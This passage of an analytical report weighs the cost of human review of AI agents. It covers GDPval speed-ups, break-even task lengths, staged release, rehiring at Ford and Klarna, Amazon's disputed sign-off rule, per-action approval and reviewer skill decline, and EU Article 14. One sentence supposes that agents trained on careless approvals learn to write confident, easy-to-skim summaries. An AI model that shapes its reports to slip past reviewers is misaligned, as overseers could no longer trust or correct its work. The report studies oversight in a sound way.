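Patwardhan and colleagues set w to the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work to the professional's. That share was 39% for GPT-5, so the expected time was about 360 minutes per task (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), a saving of 44 minutes.

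| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but it made the whole process, including review and redoing rejected work, only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o slowed the process down. If we ignore the model's running time, a single attempt saves time only when the chance that its output is acceptable (w) is greater than the review time divided by the time a professional needs to do the task (R/H), which is 27% here. Costs followed the same pattern, with GPT-5 reducing the cost per task from $361 to about $306.

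Review time limits how much a better model can speed up work. Even if every result were good enough, a professional who spent 109 minutes checking each one would work at most 3.7 times as fast as before. To save more time, a company has to shorten the reviews or skip some, as Chatrath and colleagues did by sending only low-confidence answers to a person.

GDPval's standard for a good result is also stricter than many companies need. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 results that had lost to a professional's work and rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker. If a company redid only the unusable results, it would redo at most 18% of tasks, and the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes. Using the model would then make the work 2.2 times as fast, instead of 1.12 times.

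The column for unlimited retries is based on the assumption that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success. METR's repeated runs suggest that agents often fail the same tasks again. In the extreme case, where GPT-5 always succeeds on the same 39% of tasks, allowing a second try would raise the average time to 429 minutes, longer than doing the work by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues point out an error in the other direction, because a professional who has seen the first attempt can write better instructions for the second and will probably review it faster.

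The 109 minutes come from graders who were ranking two or more pieces of work, so checking a single result might be quicker. But the model assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad result, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing results, or just under 2% of all its results, to be catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. If reviewers missed half of these, the saving of $55 per task would disappear once each missed one cost about $6,000.

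### Review costs on long tasks

The same reasoning sets a limit on how long a task can be before an agent stops saving labour. Suppose people review every attempt, throw away the failures and let the agent start again. If a review takes a share f of the time the task would take by hand, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, then

review time per success = f/s × time by hand

Even if the agent costs nothing to run, it saves labour only when s is greater than f. Under the hazard models, this condition implies a maximum task length, given here in multiples of the agent's 50% horizon.

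| Review time as a share of work by hand | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 | 17.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 27% (the GDPval average) | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The choice of hazard model matters a great deal when review is quick but hardly at all when it is slow. Software with good automatic tests might belong in the first row, and a legal opinion that a second lawyer has to work through may belong near the last. A company can find out where its own tasks belong by timing a few reviews.

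In this model, whether human review or computing is the main cost depends more on prices than on task length, although the model is sometimes used to argue that review becomes the main cost of long tasks. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour, the agent costs $10 for each hour of work it replaces, and review takes 20% of the time the work would take by hand. Review then costs $20 for each hour of work replaced, twice as much as running the agent, and halving the price of computing would cut the total by only a sixth. Retries multiply both costs equally, so review costs twice as much as computing for both a one-hour task and a one-week task.

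The imbalance was much larger in GDPval, where reviewing each task cost $86 and running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents. The ratio of review cost to running cost would probably be smaller for long tasks, because an agent that works for days uses far more computing than a model that produces one document. The ratio could rise if reviewers need a larger share of the original time to understand longer work, but GDPval does not show whether they do.

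### Choosing how far to release the agent

The closer the estimated review time is to the time the work takes by hand, the more precise the estimate needs to be. The refund company's estimate of 298 hours for selective review could be eight times too low before review took longer than working by hand. Checking every refund leaves much less room for error, because the whole saving disappears if a check takes 15 minutes instead of 12. Earlier comparisons of forecasts with live results found errors of a factor of two or more, so a full release with selective review is fairly safe in terms of labour. The bigger risk is the number and cost of missed errors.

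**Narrowing the range of cases the agent handles** helps when its errors are concentrated in certain types of case. In the earlier example, staff who take over all the disputed refunds spend 100 hours and prevent about 200 errors. They spend half an hour per error prevented, which is also the time needed to repair one, so the restriction is worthwhile if the errors would also harm customers.

A limit on steps gives the reviewer a chance to save good work. Suppose an agent with a 10-hour horizon does a 20-hour software job, and review takes 20% as long as doing the work by hand. If people review only the finished job and restart after every failure, they spend 16 hours on review under a constant hazard and about 11 under a declining hazard (shape 0.6). If they split the job into four parts, review each one and redo only those that fail, they spend about six hours under either model. The saving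 comes from the checks between parts. Without them, splitting the job would lower the chance of an error-free result from 35% to 16% under the declining-hazard model, because the agent would face the riskier early stage four times.

A third full-time reviewer would shorten the refund company's queues and add 160 paid hours a month, still leaving a saving of about 2,000 hours. A company that plans to check everything doesn't have that margin for extra reviewers.

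The refund company loses about 2,200 hours of savings for each month it delays release. Delay is worthwhile only if the company expects to learn something that could change its decision. Checking 600 random refunds takes 120 hours, so a small release with every refund checked would often be a better way to learn than waiting.

The decision to withdraw an agent should depend only on future costs, since the money spent on building it cannot be recovered. But the cost of going back to human work may have risen. If the company has dismissed its clerks, it must hire and train new ones, and meanwhile it may have to run an agent it no longer trusts. Keeping some of the clerks until live results have confirmed the forecast reduces this risk.

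### Companies that brought people back

Ford is the best-known recent case of a company returning automated work to people. Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford had moved quality checks to automated systems over several years, then put 350 experienced engineers back on the work in June 2026. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good product.

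Poon gave quality as the reason. Concluding that Ford had underestimated its review burden would be an inference, although missed defects that return as repairs and recalls fit the M × W term in the break-even condition. Ford's systems may not have been agents. Only some of the 350 were former employees, although headlines such as Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* suggest a simple swap.

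IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names the payments company Klarna among the firms rehiring after AI fell short of expectations. According to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*, some studies found that about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. This figure combines regret with rehiring, and a company can rehire because of poor quality, customer complaints or growth, so it can't be used as the probability that a review forecast will fail.

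Other companies have kept their cuts. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Salesforce cut 4,000 support roles and that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company needed fewer people. Illingworth reports that IBM's human-resources agent answers 94% of queries while the company triples its graduate hiring. IBM may want the graduates for other jobs, so the hiring doesn't show that the agent created work for people.

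### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Roytburg reports that an internal document seen by the *Financial Times* first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was removed before a meeting about them. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

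*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeats a more specific claim from the *Financial Times* that senior engineers at Amazon would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing such a rule. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

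In the same statement, Amazon calls the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the bad advice. Amazon argues that its systems should have kept one engineer's mistake from spreading so far. From the public evidence, we can reasonably conclude that managers discussed closer scrutiny of AI-assisted changes, but not that a sign-off rule took effect.

Amazon has confirmed a different review requirement, which makes peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The requirement followed a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, which a *Financial Times* report described by GeekWire linked to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Amazon attributes the problem to misconfigured access controls, which it says could happen with any developer tool. It says it added the requirement to learn from the event, not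 because the event had a big impact.

A rough calculation shows why a company might add such checks only to critical systems. Suppose a senior engineer takes 15 minutes to review a change and catches half of the dangerous ones. If a failure does damage equivalent to 10,000 hours of work, the review is worthwhile when more than one change in 20,000 would cause such a failure. If the damage is equivalent to ten hours, the review is worthwhile only when more than one change in 20 would. Applying the same sign-off rule to both kinds of system would waste most of the senior engineers' time on the less critical kind.

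### Should people approve every action?

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic opposes laws or standards that would make people approve each action an agent takes, arguing that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic would instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and step in, a test that the security newsletter Resilient Cyber highlights.

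Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its coding study supports the argument, since paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The time approvals take is also easy to underestimate. If the refund company's clerks had to approve each of six steps in 10,000 monthly refunds, at 20 seconds per approval, they would spend 333 hours a month, which is more than the whole burden under selective review. Approving only the payment, the step that is hardest to undo, would take 56 hours.

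As an alternative, Anthropic offers Plan Mode in Claude Code, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts and can still intervene later. The company finds that users most want to judge the overall strategy.

Mitchell and colleagues are much less confident that people can supervise agents in this way. Their August 2026 paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation", in which operators lose the practice and awareness they need when a machine fails because it has taken over more of their work. The paper also describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions, which may lead a reviewer to approve a sensible plan and miss a bad action. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that people can follow an agent's rapid actions closely enough to intervene in time.

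Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, and they recommend reviewing related actions in batches. But Anthropic relies on users to shift towards monitoring as they gain experience, whereas Mitchell and colleagues expect long use to weaken the skills that monitoring requires. They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, that nobody who benefits from an approval be allowed to give it, and that staff regularly do the work without AI.

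If reviewers catch fewer errors over time, a forecast based on their first month will be too optimistic. A company might decide to check every refund because its reviewers catch 90% of errors, but the checks would no longer be worth their cost once that rate fell below 79%. Careless approvals could also make later agents harder to review, because agents trained on them may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

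Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how fast reviewers' skills decline. Mitchell and colleagues also draw much of their evidence from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing, and from developers' own reports. A company can still treat the decline as a risk worth guarding against without assuming its size.

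Some precautions take little time. If the refund company's two reviewers spent a tenth of their time processing refunds by hand, they would complete 128 refunds in 32 hours a month. The agent would not handle those refunds, which would save about four hours of review, so the practice would add a net 28 hours. Selective review would still take only 326 hours a month in total.

### What Article 14 requires

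European law requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require people to approve everything those systems do. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They should also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

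Only one paragraph of the law requires people to verify individual results. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. If each person takes six minutes to check a match, 1,000 matches a month would require 200 hours of review, however accurate the system is.

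None of these duties applies yet. According to Cooley, the amending regulation that extended the deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission says the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

These categories probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not an ordinary refund agent. If so, the employer would have to pay for people with the knowledge and authority to overrule the screening agent, even if a calculation based only on labour and errors favoured running it without review. Article 14 does not set a number of review hours, so the employer would need other evidence that its oversight is effective, such as the results of planted-error tests.
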